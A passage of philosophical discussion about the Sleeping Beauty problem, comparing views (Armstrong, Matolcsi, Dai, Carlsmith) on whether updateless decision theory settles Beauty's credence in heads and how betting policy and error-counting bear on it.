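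According to Armstrong, decision theory works well here because it shows which question matters. A total utilitarian needs to know where most of her copies are, and an average utilitarian needs to know which world is actual. This helps anyone who can say what she wants a credence for, but someone who asks whether *this* coin landed tails may feel that she has already said exactly what she wants to know.

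On the remaining view, no single number is the right measure of Beauty's confidence before she leaves the room. Armstrong held this view in 2017, and Matolcsi comes close to it. It accepts that the coin landed one way or the other, that today is Monday or Tuesday, and that Beauty can find out both by leaving. The view is most plausible in stranger cases. If researchers are about to merge two identical copies of you into one person, it is hard to believe there is a definite answer to whether you have a 50% chance of dying. The view is less plausible when Beauty is about to leave the room and see the coin, since she can expect heads more or less strongly.

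Updateless decision theory is compatible with all these views, but it doesn't establish any of them. Beauty could write 1/2 or 1/3 on a card by her bed as her waking credence, or leave the card blank, and she would still pay up to 67p. So she doesn't need the number to choose well. The further conclusion that there is no such number requires Dai's premise that a belief is empty if it plays no part in decisions, and Carlsmith can reject that premise while following the same policy.

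An updateless agent still needs probabilities as weights on the possible worlds, whether those weights express belief or how much she cares about each world. The theory alone also doesn't tell an agent who only wants to be accurate what credence to report, because that depends on how she counts errors. If a researcher asks such a Beauty how likely heads is, her best policy is to say 1/3 if being wrong twice is twice as bad as being wrong once, and 1/2 if it is no worse.
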